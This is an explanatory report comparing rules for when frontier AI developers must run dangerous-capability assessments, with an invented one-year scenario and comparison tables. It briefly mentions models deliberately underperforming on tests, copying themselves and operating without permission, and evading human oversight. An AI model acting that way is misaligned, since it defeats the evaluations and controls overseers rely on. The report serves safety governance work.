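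The measure fails badly after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Yet even GPT-5 had about 500x the effective compute of GPT-4, judging by benchmark scores and the average conversion used earlier. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact. thezvi doubted this, but noted that OpenAI admitted having little held-out text to test on.

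According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledged this weakness himself, writing that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. He also wrote that companies that use different data are hard to compare, that perplexity has no direct link to any task people care about, and that the floor below which the loss cannot fall is unknown. Near that floor, smaller and smaller reductions in loss would represent larger and larger gains in ability.

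Microsoft's AI chief also said that the companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, which adds that Pachocki proposed no first limit or date. A METR employee, speaking personally, thought perplexity was still a much better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. A week later, OpenAI answered part of the criticism in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed using perplexity "alongside other evaluations" to define successive capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one.

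### Forecasts before training

A developer can also forecast a new model's abilities before each training run and use the forecast to schedule the next assessment. This is the only rule that can set a date before any dangerous ability exists, and it lets the developer book specialists and prepare safeguards in advance. If the developer forecasts that a model will be close to a threshold halfway through its run, it can assess the model at that point.

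METR has made forecasts of this kind. After testing GPT-5, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves and operating without permission. It then checked this conclusion on a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model's time horizon was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350, which was on trend. METR also found no changes critical to those risks in the model's design, training incentives or access to tools.

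A forecast based on past models holds only while developers keep building models in much the same way, so a good forecast includes a list of the changes that would make it invalid. A developer could put this list in its policy and call for a new assessment whenever one of the changes occurs.

Forecasts are weakest for abilities that nobody has seen before. Pachocki stressed that it had not been obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. An error in the forecast delays the assessment, and unlike a missed calendar date, nobody can see the mistake until someone tests the model. Developers also have a commercial reason to believe forecasts that let them continue.

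### Safety cases as a condition of training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

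The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. The training team explains how it will keep the model's behaviour in line with its instructions, contain the model and monitor it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security hole, OpenAI activates a plan to pause all affected runs.

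Under this approach, training stops unless the team can justify continuing, whereas under an interval rule it continues unless an assessment is due. The approach also applies directly to reinforcement learning, which Anthropic's 4x rule left to a time-based trigger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August the company had already held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and evaluated smaller models to gather evidence about their behaviour.

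A safety case for a model that does not exist yet has to rely on forecasts and smaller models. It is also separate from a dangerous capability assessment, though it will often need one. For example, a convincing argument that a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) will contain a model requires an estimate of how well that model can hack. A team could still write a plausible argument from old test results, and whether it was approved would depend on the quality of the reviewers.

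The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, fills some of the gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wrote that the September proposal might not be enough but would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully implemented it.

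### One year under each rule

An invented year shows how far the rules diverge. A developer fully assesses a model in month 0, when it scores 40 out of 100 on an automated test of hacking tasks. As in the earlier example, each doubling of effective compute in pretraining adds 6 points, so a 4x increase is worth 12 points and a 6x buffer about 15.5. Then four things happen:

- In month 2, the developer finishes a round of reinforcement learning that adds 3% to its training operations. The loss improves by the equivalent of only 1.2x, but the hacking score jumps to 58, the equivalent of 8x. A small research team uses the model.
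- In month 5, staff across the company start using a new model with 3.5 times the effective compute of the first, judged by the loss after pretraining. It took 1.75 times the operations and has had the same reinforcement learning. It scores 69.
- In month 8, the developer releases a small model distilled from the internal one. It scores 62.
- In month 11, the developer finishes better agent software, which raises the internal model's score to 82.

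The table gives the month in which each rule first requires a full assessment, or a safety case, after each change. The automated test requires one when the score rises 12 points above the highest score already assessed. The forecast requires one at the end of a run if the developer expects such a rise.

| Rule | Reinforcement learning (month 2) | Internal model (month 5) | Distilled release (month 8) | Agent software (month 11) | Total in the year |
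|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x effective compute or six months | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 4x training operations | None | None | None | None | 0 |
| Every three months | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| Release or large internal deployment | 5 | 5 | 8 | None | 2 |
| Automated test, rise of 12 points | 2 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| Forecast before each run | 5 | 5 | None | None | 1 |
| Safety case before reinforcement learning | 1 | 4 | None | None | 2 |

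Under the rule of 4x plus six months, the gain in month 2 exceeds the whole 6x buffer, but no full assessment starts for another four months. The compute trigger never applies, because the pretrained model stops at 3.5x. During the last of those four months, the whole company is using a model whose hacking ability is equivalent to a 28x increase in effective compute over the model assessed in month 0.

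The automated test detects the first jump immediately but misses the internal model, which scores 11 points above the version assessed in month 2, one point below the 12-point trigger. The developer therefore releases a distilled model in month 8 without having fully assessed either that model or its parent. The test also detects the effect of the agent software only if the developer repeats it with the new software.

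The forecast fails in month 2 because the developer based it on the loss and so predicted a gain of about 2 points, when the actual gain was 18. Small trial runs might have revealed the larger effect. The safety case comes earliest, in month 1, but its reviewers would have the same poor forecast. They could stop the run once the gain appeared only if someone tested the model partway through.

The quarterly calendar looks good partly because each of the four changes happens to come a month before an assessment. If the reinforcement learning had ended in the first week of the year, the delay before the next assessment would have been almost three months.

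### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Early warning | Measurement | Outside checking | Cost | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x effective compute or six months | Good for large pretraining runs, poor for reinforcement learning | Difficult | Dates only | Moderate | Pick a low estimate |
| Training operations | Poor | Easy | Regulators with access to logs | Low | Put its effort into methods instead of larger runs |
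| Fixed calendar | Late by up to one interval | Easy | Anyone, if the dates are public | Predictable, and higher for short intervals | Test just before a new model is ready |
| Release or large internal deployment | None during training | Easy for releases, vague for internal use | Releases only | Rises with the number of models | Keep a model with a small team, or call it a minor update |
| Automated test | Good until scores level off | Easy until scores level off | Anyone with access to the model | Low | Use weak prompts or narrow tests |
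| Forecast | Potentially the earliest | Difficult | Only afterwards, if published | Low | Forecast slow progress |
| Safety case | Before training, if the forecasts are good | No single number | Auditors and oversight boards | High | Leave out awkward evidence |

Outside checks can be weaker than they look, even when outsiders have access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its report. METR said it had not changed any conclusions because of the review, but warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

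Operations and effective compute work poorly together because both miss the same gains from reinforcement learning and agent software. The automated test and the deployment rule complement each other much better. In the invented year, the test would catch the reinforcement learning in month 2, and the deployment rule would catch the internal model in month 5 and the release in month 8. In month 11, the agent software would raise the best score by 13 points, from 69 to 82, so the test would catch that too. The developer would do four full assessments, as many as under the quarterly calendar, and each would start in the month of the change. The assessment in month 8 could be much lighter than the others, since the developer would have assessed the stronger parent model three months before.

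A calendar limit is still useful as a backstop. It covers abilities that the automated test leaves out, and it applies even when scores have levelled off or the model is deliberately underperforming. At the pace of recent years, six months would probably be enough, because the other rules would normally trigger an assessment first. A developer whose research had sped up would need a shorter limit.

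Developers can also use forecasts and automated tests to check each other. If a developer predicts a gain of 2 points and measures 18, its forecasts are unreliable for that kind of training, which is a reason for a full assessment whatever the score. The error would also undermine a safety case, because the argument for continuing the run would have relied on the forecast. Combining these methods suits reinforcement learning, where developers have the least experience to base forecasts on.

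The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, combines rules in a similar way. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats evaluation as integral throughout a model's life, and developers run lighter evaluations at trigger points such as elapsed time or stage of development. According to the law firm Kennedys, developers also review their whole safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it inadequate.

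The Code lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable and choose the trigger points for assessments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must define measurable risk levels in advance and can't loosen them just before a release. A developer that used only elapsed time as a trigger would not find the gain in month 2 until its next scheduled assessment, while one that added a trigger for each round of reinforcement learning would find it immediately.

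OpenAI's procedures under the Code cover some post-training gains. The company must revise its report on a model if post-training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations raise its risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But OpenAI applies these procedures to models it has deployed externally. It applies them to internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. In the invented year, they would not cover the risk that someone steals the internal model in month 5 and uses it for hacking.
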